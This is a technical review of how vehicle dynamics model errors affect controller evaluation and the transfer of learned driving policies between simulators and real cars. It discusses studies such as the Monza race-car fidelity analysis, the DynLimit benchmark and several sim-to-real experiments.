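When adjusting parameters no longer helps, a modeller can train a neural network to predict the error that remains and add its output to the simulation. The simulator computes the next state with its own equations $f$, and the network adds a correction $\delta$ that depends on the state $s_t$ and the command $u_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t) + \delta(s_t, u_t)$$

The network can represent effects that no parameter covers, such as a tyre force missing from the equations. It learns from the difference between what the simulator predicted and what the vehicle did.

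Soloiu, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Development and Testing*, sent identical commands to a real vehicle and to its copy in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator. They trained a model to predict the difference between the two and fed its predictions back into Gazebo at every step. They measured the improvement by repeating the original experiments, which shows that the correction can reproduce motions it learned from, but not that it works on new ones. *Data-Driven Modeling and Correction of Vehicle Dynamics* (2025) started from a simplified bicycle model of a small-scale car and trained a correction on only 500 pairs of measurements. In a five-second test from a new starting state, the corrected model followed all the measured variables closely.

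A learned correction affects the state it receives at the next step. If it pushes the car slightly too far, the training data may not contain the resulting state, and the next correction can be worse. *Marinarium* (2026), a paper on a test facility for underwater and space robots, adds a learned correction network to PhysX and evaluates it on 7,998 recorded trajectories of an underwater robot. The paper shows one trajectory on which the correction makes the simulation more accurate and another on which the correction becomes unstable but the uncorrected physics does not.

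The usual protection is to keep the correction small. *DynSSM* (2026) first predicts the car's velocities and yaw rate with a physical model whose parameters must stay within fixed bounds. Then it adds

$$\delta = \lambda_r\; g_r \odot s_\Delta \odot r,$$

where $r$ is the network's raw output, $s_\Delta$ limits the correction for each variable, $g_r$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_r$ sets the overall size ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry). The correction is meant for actuator delay, errors in the tyre curve near its peak, and local changes in the road surface. This design limits the damage of a bad correction, but it also limits how large a modelling error the network can repair.

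*DELTA* corrects the model while the car is driving instead of beforehand. On the same-track tests, it cut the physics-based model's two-second error by a further 12 to 32% in three of the pairings, mostly by removing a steady sideways bias. When it was added to plain extrapolation, the effect ranged from a 10% reduction in error to a 4% increase, so the correction needs a reasonable vehicle model to work with.

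A network trained on SceneFactory's teacher would also copy the teacher's faults.

### The teacher's own error

Write $d(S,T)$ for the distance between where the student ends up and where the teacher ends up, and use $R$ for the real car. Distances obey

$$\big|\,d(T,R) - d(S,T)\,\big| \;\le\; d(S,R) \;\le\; d(T,R) + d(S,T).$$

If the student stops 1 m from the teacher, and the teacher stops 6 m from where the real car would, the student's error is between 5 and 7 m. A perfect fit would make the error exactly 6 m, which could be worse than before. Calibration measures only $d(S,T)$, and a small $d(S,T)$ is compatible with any value of $d(T,R)$.

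In SceneFactory, the student brakes at 6.2 m/s² and needs about 16 m to stop from 50 km/h, while a car using all the grip of dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 1.0 would need about 10 m. The straight-line runs have the lowest loss of any group, so the teacher probably brakes about as weakly as the student. Even with this close match, a policy trained in such a car would learn to brake early, and emergency braking tests would include collisions that a real car might avoid.

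A simulated car can have a validated tyre model and still have the wrong brakes, mass or springs. *VehDyn* notes that the game-engine cars in simulated driving datasets were never intended as a reference for vehicle dynamics. The benchmark takes its reference motion from CarSim and uses CARLA only to draw the scene. CarSim is a better reference than a game engine, but how well its output matches a particular car also depends on whether someone has entered that car's measured properties.

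*SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SceneFactory, no longer uses the calibrated student. It gives each wheel a tyre force proportional to its slip angle, up to a friction limit, and runs the physics at 240 steps per second. Zhu, Tian and colleagues write that applying a simulated result to a real road also requires validating the model. Every wheel has the same cornering stiffness, 55,000 N/rad, which makes 110,000 N/rad per axle. That is close to the stiffness of the Leaf's rear axle but more than one and a half times that of its front axle. If the centre of mass is also midway between the axles, the understeer constant $K$ is zero, and the car would turn like the kinematic model at every speed until its tyres approached the friction limit.

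## How model error changes the measured performance of a controller

Developers usually want to know whether a controller that reacts to the car's motion would score the same on a real car. SceneFactory's calibration does not establish this because it measures error in replay, and feedback can shrink or amplify a model's error.

### Why open-loop error is a poor guide

Take the Nissan Leaf at 20 m/s again. With the same fixed steering angle, the kinematic and dynamic single-track models are nearly 3 m apart after two seconds. Now let a controller steer both around a curve with a radius of 135 m. It starts from the 0.02 radians that the kinematic model needs, and adds $k = 0.1$ radians for every metre that the car is off its line. The kinematic car needs no extra steering and stays on the line. The dynamic car understeers, so it drifts outwards until its offset $e$ produces the missing steering:

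$$e = \frac{K v^2 \kappa}{k} = \frac{0.0187}{0.1} \approx 0.19 \text{ m}$$

The offset stays at 19 cm however long the curve is, and a controller that also accumulates past offsets would remove it. A test that scores lane position would therefore make the kinematic model look almost right, and the error would show only in the steering angle.

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for a control-engineering software library, shows the opposite effect with three textbook systems, written in the usual shorthand for differential equations:

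$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}$$

$P_1$ rises smoothly towards a final value with a time constant of one second when given a constant input. $P_2$ is the same system with two extra lags of 25 milliseconds each, much like a car with a slightly slow steering actuator. Their open-loop responses almost coincide, and with noisy measurements it would be very hard to tell them apart. But when a feedback loop subtracts the output from the input, $P_1$ settles within a few hundredths of a second, while $P_2$ oscillates more and more wildly because feedback makes the system so fast that a total lag of 50 milliseconds is now long. The output of $P_3$ grows without bound when there is no feedback, yet under feedback $P_3$ behaves almost exactly like $P_1$.

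The ν-gap measures this kind of similarity on a scale from 0 (interchangeable under feedback) to 1. It is 0.89 between $P_1$ and $P_2$ and 0.02 between $P_1$ and $P_3$. The same vehicle model can also be good enough for testing a gentle controller but misleading for an aggressive one. With $P_2$, the feedback loop is unstable at a gain of 1 but becomes stable below about 0.84, so a gain of 0.2 is stable.

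In *Robust Path Following Control for Vehicles with Uncertain Steering Resistance* (2026), a simulated car had half the steering resistance that its controllers assumed. A conventional controller lost the path altogether, while one that estimates the model error and compensates for it stayed within about 0.65 m of the path. The compensating controller followed the path well with mismatches of up to 25%, so its good score would be very weak evidence that the simulator had the right steering resistance.

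Many controllers also contain a vehicle model, which they use to plan ahead. This planning depends on how the predicted motion changes when the command changes slightly, which ordinary prediction error does not measure. In *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (2022), a drone model trained on 8 flights predicted motion less accurately than one trained on 24 flights, but a controller using it followed the target path better, probably because the model's derivatives were more accurate. Similarly, *DynSSM* reports that a racing controller using its model had the shortest lap times, although the model did not have the lowest error on every open-loop measure.

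### A race car at Monza

In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich measured how model error affects a controller's performance by comparing simulation with a full-size car. Their reference is the fastest autonomous lap their team's Dallara AV-21 drove at Monza during an Indy Autonomous Challenge race in June 2023. The car reached 267 km/h and sideways accelerations of up to 15 m/s².

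They ran the team's driving software in simulation, with the settings it had on the day, and replayed the target trajectories from the recording, so the controller had to follow the same line at the same speeds as the real car. The controller outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, which a second controller converts into throttle, brake pressure and gear. The vehicle model moves the car, simulated sensors measure the motion, and the software's state estimator passes its estimate back to the first controller.

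The base model is a multibody model with 14 degrees of freedom and 35 state variables. It includes Magic Formula tyres, a separate suspension for each wheel, downforce, an engine, and a steering actuator with a delay and a lag. The team had the car's setup data but no tyre data or exact suspension geometry, so they started with the parameters of a high-performance road tyre and scaled them until the simulated laps resembled the recorded one. They then made seven altered versions, five with part of the model removed or simplified and two with one parameter changed by 10%.

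#### The two metrics

The first metric is the maximum lateral error, the farthest the car gets from its target line anywhere on the lap:

$$d_{\max} = \max_{s}\,|d(s)|$$

Here $d(s)$ is the sideways offset at distance $s$ along the track. Sagmeister and colleagues rejected the more common average offset because their controller is designed to leave the target line as long as its predictions, with a margin for uncertainty, stay inside a permitted tube around the line. A large average offset can therefore be intentional.

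The second metric, the lateral error disparity, compares the whole curve of offsets with a reference curve $d_{\text{ref}}$, such as the real car's:

$$d_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{s_{\max}}\int_0^{s_{\max}} \big(d(s)-d_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)^2\,|d_{\text{ref}}(s)|\,ds$$

The factor $|d_{\text{ref}}|$ gives more weight to places where the real car was far from its line. If the real car is 0.6 m off and the simulated one 0.4 m, that spot contributes 0.024 m³. The same 0.2 m difference contributes 0.004 m³ where the real car is only 0.1 m off. The metric gives no weight to places where the real car was on its line, even if the simulated car was a metre away.

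#### Results on the recorded lap

Identical simulations gave different results because the software modules run asynchronously and the controller's solver is not deterministic. Sagmeister and colleagues therefore ran every model 30 times.

| Model | Typical gap to the real car's maximum lateral error | Disparity, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 m | – |
| 10% less downforce | 0.1 m | Within 1% |
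| No actuator delay or lag | 0.1 m | Higher |
| No load transfer between wheels | 0.2 m | 9% lower |
| Basic Magic Formula with fewer parameters | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
| Single-track | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
| Linear tyres | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Three times as high |
| 10% less grip and tyre stiffness | Large spread between runs | Within 11% |

The gaps of 0.3 to 0.4 m are more than 40% of the real value, which puts the real car's maximum at roughly 0.7 m. The base model's average is then about 14% off, although its best run came within 2.7%. Every model except the one with less grip tended to underestimate the real car's maximum, so a developer relying on those models would have thought the controller better than it was.

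The maximum occurred at the same point on the track in all the models. Sagmeister and colleagues tried to tune the base model to match that point more closely, but this made the match much worse over the rest of the lap. They suspect a local disturbance such as wind or dirt on the track, but have no data to check this.

Although the maximum matches well, there are larger differences elsewhere. The single-track model's disparity was 0.13 m³, which implies about 0.07 m³ for the base model. Taken at face value, that figure means the base model's offset typically differed from the real one by at least 0.3 m in the places that the metric counts. This lower bound comes from dividing 0.07 m³ by the largest possible weight, 0.7 m, and taking the square root.

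#### Results closer to the limit

The second experiment kept the path and scaled the speed of the whole lap up or down. Driving 5% faster raises the peak target for sideways acceleration from 14.4 to about 15.9 m/s². The speed was increased until the controller could no longer complete the lap with the base model. The real car never drove these laps, so the base model is the reference. The two experiments took more than 550 runs.

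For most of the altered models, the disparity grew exponentially as the car neared its limit, but the basic Magic Formula showed no clear trend. Leaving out the actuator dynamics had much the same effect at all speeds until just before the limit. Near the limit, the model with 10% less grip differed from the base model more than any of the simplified models did, by a factor of over 18. At low accelerations, it was the closest of all to the base model.

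Errors in grip probably affect a controller's measured performance more than leaving out load transfer or suspension geometry because they change the car's maximum acceleration. If the base car can reach at most 16 m/s², a car with 10% less grip can reach only 14.4 m/s², so no controller can drive a lap that requires 15 m/s². Leaving out load transfer or suspension geometry mostly changes how the car behaves as it approaches its limit.

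Because the disparity is computed from squared differences, a factor of 18 in disparity corresponds to a factor of only about 4 in metres.

Sagmeister and colleagues conclude that correct parameters matter more than modelling every dynamic effect in detail. They advise against evaluating controllers on single-track models or linear tyre models. They accept the basic Magic Formula when full tyre data are unavailable, and recommend a simple treatment of load transfer for highly dynamic driving. They also recommend always modelling the actuators, since including even a delay and a lag improved the simulation.

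### How far the Monza result carries

The conclusion about parameters holds close to the limit, but not on the lap that the real car drove. On that lap, the form of the tyre model mattered more than the exact amount of grip, even though acceleration peaked at 14.4 m/s². Removing 10% of the grip changed the disparity by 11%, while simplifying the tyre formula raised it by over 75% and using linear tyres tripled it. An ordinary road test is even further from the limit, so the factor of 18 is of little use to its designers, except for emergency manoeuvres and slippery roads.

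The comparison also favours the base model, because Sagmeister and colleagues fitted it in closed loop to the same lap they used to evaluate it, and the altered versions kept its parameters without a new fit. This is a fair way to test the effect of removing part of the model, but it does not show how good a single-track model could be, because a refit might have compensated for some of the missing load transfer. Without a held-out lap, the comparison also does not show how the base model would perform on a different track or another day.

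The real car also drove the lap only once. Over 30 laps, its maximum lateral error would have varied too, by an unknown amount. That variation could exceed the base model's 0.1 m gap, which would make the ranking of the best three models meaningless. The variation is less likely to explain the gaps of 0.3 to 0.4 m.

The controller's designers built it to tolerate disturbances and errors in its vehicle model, and Sagmeister and colleagues note that a less sophisticated controller's performance could differ more between the models being compared. They also point out that a race car is very stiff. A softer car pitches and rolls more, so leaving out load transfer might change the results more, though they expect similar trends.

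Overestimating grip also does more harm than underestimating it. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (2026) tested a small-scale car on ordinary rubber tyres and on the same tyres covered with a smooth, slippery film. On the film-covered tyres, a controller using data from the matching tyres had a median tracking error of 1.5 cm. Using data from the rubber tyres made it overestimate the grip and added another 1.5 cm. On the rubber tyres, using data from the film-covered tyres made it underestimate the grip, but it took the corners about as accurately as with matching data.

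### Passing and failing near the friction limit

Safety tests often end in a pass or a fail instead of an error in metres. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynLimit*, built a benchmark that records passes and failures as a function of how much a manoeuvre asks of the tyres. For a reference path with accelerations $a_x$ and $a_y$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$, the demand is

$$D = \max_t \frac{\sqrt{a_x(t)^2+a_y(t)^2}}{\mu g}.$$

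The 135 m curve at 20 m/s has a demand of 0.34 on a road with $\mu = 0.9$, 0.50 with $\mu = 0.6$, and 1.0 with $\mu = 0.3$. If the demand is above 1, no car can follow the reference exactly, but a controller may still pass the test by slowing down or taking another line.

The benchmark has eight families of tasks, each with three friction settings and five levels of difficulty. In six of the families, the levels range from a demand of 0.5 to 1.3. Of the other two, one varies the difference in friction between the left and right wheels, and the other varies the drop in friction partway through a curve. Xiao and colleagues tested three ways of steering, all with the same speed controller. Pure pursuit aims at a point on the path a fixed 12 m ahead. The Stanley controller corrects heading and sideways offset together. The lattice planner chooses among local paths and follows its choice with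 pure pursuit.

That gave 360 runs. The table shows how many of the 15 tasks in each family each method passed.

| Task family | Pure pursuit | Stanley | Lattice planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Braking to a line | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Braking and steering around an obstacle | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Accelerating out of a corner | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Double lane change | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slalom | 3 | 3 | 0 |
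| Braking with different grip left and right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Friction drop in a curve | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **All 120 tasks** | **53** | **46** | **49** |

The totals are close, but they come from different tasks. The lattice planner never completed a double lane change or a slalom, and made up the difference on other tasks. Even within a family, two controllers can pass the same number of tests without passing the same ones. When braking with different grip on the left and right, Stanley passed all five levels on the most slippery setting and one on the middle setting, while pure pursuit passed four and two. On the most slippery setting, pure pursuit left the road at the third level but passed the second and fourth, so reporting only the highest level passed would have hidden that failure.

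The results for braking to a line show how the limits of a vehicle and its controller can be mistaken for the limit of tyre grip. All three methods passed up to a demand of 0.9 on the two more slippery surfaces, but only up to 0.5 on the surface with the most grip. They managed stops at about 5.3 m/s² and failed at about 6.2 m/s². This would fit a simulated car whose speed controller and brakes cannot exceed a deceleration between those values, whatever the tyres allow.

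Xiao and colleagues deliberately left the vehicle model uncalibrated because it only had to be the same for every method. It is a dynamic bicycle model of a 1,500 kg car with a combined limit on braking and cornering forces, and they do not compare it with any real car. The passing results therefore apply only to this simulated car. But the benchmark shows that a pass and a failure can be so close that a small model error could turn one into the other.

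Eighteen further runs narrowed down two of the transitions between passing and failing. On the curve with $\mu = 0.6$, pure pursuit passed at a demand of 0.85 and failed at 0.90. If the real road had 10% less grip than the simulated one, the manoeuvre that passed at 0.85 would have a true demand of 0.94, and on this evidence the car would leave the road. In one failed run, a corner of the car crossed the road edge by 0.09 mm. Stanley passed the same task with 1.57 m to spare, although its car slid more. Its peak sideslip angle (the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels) was 15.4 degrees, compared with 10.5.

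A final 72 runs shifted the car's starting position sideways by 10 or 20 cm, and no result changed between pass and fail. The outcomes are therefore fairly stable away from the pass/fail transitions, although none of these runs used the demands right next to one.

### Whether rankings hold on real hardware

Simulation could still be useful if its scores were wrong but put controllers in the right order. Write the real error of controller $i$ as

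$$r_i = s_i + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s_i$ is its error in simulation, $b$ is the part of the sim-to-real gap that affects all controllers equally, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part specific to this one. The shared part cancels out of any comparison. Two controllers swap places only if the difference between their specific parts exceeds the difference between their simulated scores. Sagmeister and colleagues used a single controller, so their study cannot show whether this happens.

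Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, call such a swap a performance flip. They say it typically happens because a controller exploits something unrealistic in the simulator, such as overly smooth dynamics or perfect sensors. Their paper contains no new measurements, but others have tested small cars both in simulation and on hardware.

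*A critical evaluation of Pure Pursuit, MPC and MPCC* (Kong, Fisher and Evans, 2024) compared these controllers in simulation and on a 1:10 scale race car. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises the next few commands using a vehicle model, and the contouring version, MPCC, also chooses its own line and speed. In a simulator with a kinematic model, MPCC had the fastest laps and MPC coped best with noise and delay. On the real car, the simpler pure pursuit controller did best and MPC did worst. Kong and colleagues attribute this to computing time. Pure pursuit sent 8.77 commands per second, MPC 5 and MPCC about 3. At 5 m/s, the car travels about 0.6 m between commands with pure pursuit and 1.6 m with MPCC.

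*From Simulation to Reality* (Kellerman, 2026, Stellenbosch University) summarises follow-up work by Kong that found a different main cause. The car's estimate of its own position was jittery and about 226 milliseconds old, and MPC needs an accurate starting position for its predictions. After Kong filtered the estimate, compensated for the delay and penalised rapid steering on straights, MPC drove smoothly at up to 2 m/s. MPCC still failed because the onboard computer could update its commands only three times a second. A better vehicle model would not have fixed the position estimate or the slow update rate.

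Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between simulated and real rankings in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*. They combined three simple steering controllers with two path planners, and drove each of the six combinations five times on a 1:10 scale car and five times in a matching simulation. An external camera system supplied the real car's position, so the car did not have to localise itself, and the controllers needed less than half a millisecond per command. For each measure, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

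| Measure | Rank correlation between simulation and hardware |
|---|---|
| Smoothness of speed commands | 0.94 |
| Typical distance from the path | 0.89 |
| Largest distance from the path | 0.89 |
| Smoothness of turning commands | 0.77 |
| Time to reach the goal | 0.60 |
| Heading error | 0.37 |
| Distance from the goal at the end | 0.03 |
| Distance driven relative to the plan | −0.71 |

With only six combinations, even 0.77 is weak evidence, since about one random ordering in twenty would agree that well. The controllers also differed a lot from one another, which makes their ranking easy to reproduce. Two controllers swapped places on typical distance from the path in only one case, where their simulated errors differed by just 0.8 mm.

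The measures that transferred badly mostly depend on speed, which the simulation modelled incorrectly. The simulated car drove at exactly the commanded speed, while the real car had no speed feedback and went faster than commanded, averaging 0.67 m/s in one combination with a nominal speed of 0.35 m/s. This error also hid a difference between planners that matters for smooth driving. In simulation, the choice of planner changed the roughness of the turning commands by at most 0.03 rad/s². On the real car, the planner that respects the car's turning circle made the commands rougher by 0.14 to 0.84 rad/s², depending on the controller.

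Model errors can also make a simulation too pessimistic. Saeed and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Dominguez and others in which the Stanley controller became unstable above 25 km/h in simulation when using its low-speed settings, but was slightly more accurate than the other controllers on the real vehicle.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) proposes measuring the agreement between simulation and reality as the linear correlation between several methods' simulated and real scores. Saeed and colleagues report that, for nine navigation programs on an indoor robot, the correlation for success rate was 0.18, and nine pairs of programs ranked in a different order in reality than in simulation. Adjusting the simulator's parameters raised the correlation to 0.844. The parameters were adjusted to increase that same correlation, much as Sagmeister and colleagues fitted their model to the lap they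 judged it on, so a tenth program would be a fairer test of the adjusted simulator.

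## Learned policies moved from one vehicle model to another

An engineer who designs a steering controller knows which vehicle model they tuned it on, but a learned policy doesn't contain the equations of the model it was trained on. Reinforcement learning tries out commands, scores the results and makes the better-scoring commands more likely, so the policy comes to suit the car used in training.

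SceneFactory's policy outputs a steering command between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by the car's steering limit. On a kinematic bicycle model with a 2.6 m wheelbase and a 30-degree limit, a bend with a 20 m radius needs 7.4 degrees at the front wheel, so the policy learns to output about 0.25. On a car with a 25.8-degree limit, the same command produces 6.4 degrees and a radius of 23 m. If that car also understeers like the Nissan Leaf, the radius at 10 m/s is 29 m. The policy can steer more once the car drifts wide, but how well it corrects depends on how often it practised recovering from such errors.

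A policy can also learn to rely on manoeuvres no real car can perform. Under the kinematic model, the simulated car can take any bend at any speed, so training gives the policy no incentive to slow down unless the reward penalises fast cornering.

Write $J_f(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with vehicle model $f$. Training looks for the policy $\pi_f$ that makes $J_f$ as large as possible. A held-out test on new roads measures $J_f(\pi_f)$ again, with different maps but the same car. It can catch a policy that has memorised its training roads, but not one that fits its car too closely. For that, a tester has to swap in another vehicle model $g$ and measure the drop

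$$J_f(\pi_f) - J_g(\pi_f).$$

### SceneFactory's cross-test

Zhu and colleagues measured this drop in both directions. They trained one policy on SceneFactory's physics-based car and another on a kinematic bicycle model, with the same scenes, observations, rewards and learning settings. They ran each policy on both vehicle models in 64 scenes that neither policy had trained on. The scenes contain 624 cars, and the policy under test drives all of them. A car succeeds if it gets within 3 m of its goal.

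| Trained on | Tested on | Reached the goal | Collided | Reached the goal without colliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Bicycle | 100.0% | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| Bicycle | Physics | 47.3% | 14.7% | 32.6–47.3% |
| Physics | Physics | 80.1% | 4.6% | 75.5–80.1% |
| Physics | Bicycle | 99.5% | 48.2% | 51.3–51.8% |

The last column is derived from the two before it and does not appear in the paper. During these tests the simulator logs a collision and lets the car drive on, so the success rate includes cars that crashed before arriving. When 99.5% of cars arrive and 48.2% collide, almost half must have done both.

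Zhu and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on the physics-based car can also drive the simpler bicycle-model car, but not the other way round. The last column supports a weaker version of this conclusion. Both policies drive much worse on the unfamiliar car, but the physics-trained policy loses less. Its rate of collision-free arrivals falls by 24 to 29 percentage points, compared with 49 to 64 points for the bicycle-trained policy.

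Reaching the goal is also a weak test on the bicycle model. Both policies score almost 100% there, and the physics-trained one does better than on the car it trained with. The bicycle always goes where its front wheel points. It also has no contact response, so a car that hits another can presumably drive on unaffected, while a physics-based car may get stuck. The collision rates are also hard to compare, because SceneFactory detects a collision by a contact force above 25 N, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain how that works for a model without contact forces. The collision rate covers only contact between cars. Road edges in SceneFactory are not solid, so a car that cuts across a kerb and reaches its goal still counts as a success.

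On the other hand, 48.2% may overstate the number of driving mistakes, because every collision involves at least two cars and one car's mistake can add both to the count.

#### What else differed between the two cars

Zhu and colleagues attribute the bicycle-trained policy's failures to the lack of sideways slip and suspension movement in training, and the physics-trained policy's collisions to over-steering, as it compensates for forces that the bicycle doesn't have. Different steering limits could produce the same pattern without any tyre slip. The main text gives a limit of 30 degrees for both models, but the physics-based car's fitted limit is 25.8 degrees. If the car used its fitted limit and the bicycle used 30 degrees, the same command would turn the bicycle's wheel 16% further. The physics-trained policy would then over-steer on the bicycle, and the bicycle-trained policy would under-steer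 on the physics-based car.

A 16% error alone probably would not make half of the cars fail, because the policy keeps correcting its steering. Delay makes those corrections harder. The physics-based car's steering takes roughly 0.06 seconds to respond, while the bicycle model's seems to respond at once. The policy has no memory, and its observations do not include the steering angle or the yaw rate, so it cannot detect that the wheels are still moving toward the commanded angle. A policy trained on the bicycle model might therefore keep adding steering before its earlier commands have taken full effect.

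The bicycle model updates every 1/30 of a second and the physics-based model every 1/120. This difference probably matters less, because in a bend of 20 m radius at 10 m/s the car's heading changes by less than one degree per bicycle-model step. The two models may also accelerate and brake differently, but the bicycle model's values aren't in the paper.

The largest drop, from 100% to 47%, is probably not due to chance. A later version of the physics-trained policy, with about twice as much training, reached 77.9% of goals on dry asphalt, compared with 80.1% for the earlier version. Differences of a few points between training runs are therefore plausible, but not one this large. The drop is real for these two simulated cars, but its cause is still unknown.

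A controlled version would start with the bicycle and add the physics-based car's properties one at a time, testing the same bicycle-trained policy after each change:

1. the 25.8-degree steering limit
2. the steering delay
3. the throttle and brake response
4. the shorter time step
5. tyre slip, using a dynamic single-track model
6. suspension and contact, which gives the full physics-based car

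The step at which the success rate drops sharply would point to the cause, though some properties may do harm only in combination. Each run should end at the first collision or road-edge crossing, and training each policy several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The experiment also needs a third vehicle, ideally a real one, that neither policy trained on. The physics-based car is a poor substitute for a real one because it may deviate from its reference by several metres in the steering runs.

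### Three training models and one test car

Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, came closer to this design. They trained policies on several vehicle models and tested every policy on the same, more detailed car in BeamNG, a simulator with deformable vehicles. Training in BeamNG ran at only about two steps per second, so they recorded eight hours of human driving in it and fitted faster models to the recordings. One was a kinematic bicycle model with small neural networks that convert pedal and steering commands into acceleration and steering rate. Another was a dynamic single-track model with Magic Formula tyres, in which a network estimates the uncertain parameters within physical bounds. The last was a Transformer, a neural network with no built-in physics. Training on these models ran at about 6,000 steps per second.

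The policies had to follow a given trajectory. The table shows the results for dry asphalt, with the last two columns measured in BeamNG on a 2.8 km race track.

| Training model | Model's position error after one second | Success rate in the training model | Average distance from the line in BeamNG | Average steering change between commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic bicycle | 0.54 m | 91.7% | 0.09 m | 1.8% of full lock |
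| Dynamic single-track | 0.33 m | 92.1% | 0.09 m | 0.7% |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 94.4% | 0.09 m | 3.4% |

All three policies completed the track without further training, including the one trained on the bicycle model. The Transformer predicted the car's motion most accurately and gave its policy the highest success rate in training, yet that policy steered least smoothly in BeamNG. Gu and colleagues suggest that a very flexible model contains more small errors for a policy to exploit. The single-track model produced the best driver, but a developer choosing by open-loop error or by score in the training model would not have picked it.

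Three differences may explain why this bicycle-trained policy transferred when SceneFactory's collapsed. Its bicycle model was fitted to recordings of how the BeamNG car responds to pedals and steering, so a command had nearly the same effect on both cars. Its task was easier, with a trajectory to follow and no traffic on the test track. It also received the car's sideways velocity and yaw rate. When Gu and colleagues gave it only the speed, its average distance from the line rose from 0.09 m to 0.26 m. The error of the policy trained on the Transformer model rose from 0.09 m to 0.50 m, while that of the policy trained on the single-track model barely changed. These results make slip alone a less convincing explanation for SceneFactory's collapse, because mismatched commands and missing observations may matter at least as much. The two experiments differ in so many ways, though, that the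 comparison can only suggest this.

### Waypoints, pedals and what lies between

Policies that output throttle, steering and brake have to learn how the car responds. A policy can instead output waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and let a tracking controller account for the car's response, as in nuPlan. Engineers can then move the policy to another car by retuning only the controller. But the controller adds tracking error, and the policy may still plan a path that the new car cannot follow.

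Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap*, found a way to train pedal-and-steering policies as if they produced waypoints. Their method takes the policy's next few commands, runs them through a kinematic bicycle model with a fixed 2.9 m wheelbase, and compares the resulting positions $\hat w_k$ with the positions $w_k$ that the recorded car reached:

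$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert \hat w_k - w_k\rVert_1$$

The bicycle equations are differentiable, so training can trace a position error back to the command that caused it. Training penalizes a small steering error early in the sequence more than the same error at the end, because the early error shifts every later position.

On ten difficult CARLA routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark, this raised the driving score of one existing policy from 51.7 to 67.7 and of another from 43.6 to 62.8. To test whether the vehicle model itself helped, Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary neural network that converts commands to waypoints. For the second policy, the network scored slightly higher than the bicycle model on a benchmark where traffic ignores the car (84.5 against 83.3), but lower on one where traffic can react (21.0 against 27.3). The bicycle model's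 built-in geometry seems to help most where errors can build up. The researchers do not report moving a trained policy to a different car, and the trained policy still outputs pedal and steering commands.

Some output formats, such as curvature and speed, lie between the two. They mean the same thing on a hatchback and a van, and a short calculation converts them into commands for a particular vehicle.

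### Transfers to real vehicles

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Sim2Real-AD* to move a policy from CARLA to a full-size electric Ford E-Transit van, with no training on real driving data. The policy outputs a curvature $\kappa$ and a target speed. The kinematic bicycle formula gives the steering angle, $\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$, where $L$ is the wheelbase, and a feedback controller controls the pedals to reach the target speed. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes, roughly half of it spent on the camera. Looking up the wheelbase (3.67 m) and the steering limit (38.5 degrees) took two minutes, and tuning the speed controller took ten.

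The van attempted each of three tasks 20 times. It succeeded in 90% of trials when following a car, 80% when passing a static obstacle, and 75% at a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby. A second policy, trained with a different reward and converted the same way, succeeded in 70%, 25% and 10% of trials, respectively. The conversion allowed both policies to drive the van, but it couldn't correct a policy's poor decisions.

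These trials provide little evidence about vehicle models at normal road speeds. Huang and colleagues ran all of them on one day, with a speed cap of 15 km/h, and call the result a proof of concept. If the van understeered like the Leaf, tyre slip would change its curvature by only about 3% at that speed. Under Huang and colleagues' error bound, a constant curvature error $\epsilon$ moves the car sideways by up to $v^2T^2\epsilon/2$ after $T$ seconds. For an error of 0.005 per metre, the bound is 4 cm after one second at 15 km/h and 1 m at 72 km/h.

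On ten CARLA routes, replacing direct pedal and steering commands with curvature and speed lowered the success rate from 57% to 37%, although both figures are uncertain with so few routes. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lag in the speed controller and to the conversion from curvature to steering in tight turns. Switching to the camera-based observations available on the van lowered the success rate further, to 27%. The van had higher success rates because its tasks were easier, whereas the CARLA routes had dense traffic and signals.

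#### Making the car follow the model

Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, did the reverse of calibration and controlled a real car so that it moved like the model. They trained a policy on a kinematic bicycle model. During the real drive, a computer on board keeps simulating that bicycle as a virtual car, and the policy drives the virtual car. A Stanley controller steers the real one along the virtual car's path, while its acceleration comes from

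$$a = a_V + 1.5\,(s_V - s) + 1.0\,(v_V - v),$$

where $a_V$, $s_V$ and $v_V$ are the virtual car's acceleration, position along the path and speed, and $s$ and $v$ belong to the real car. The position and speed of the virtual car are those from one time step (0.1 seconds) earlier, so that the real car stays just behind. If the real car falls too far back, the virtual one skips an update and waits. If the real car gets ahead, the virtual one takes two steps at once.

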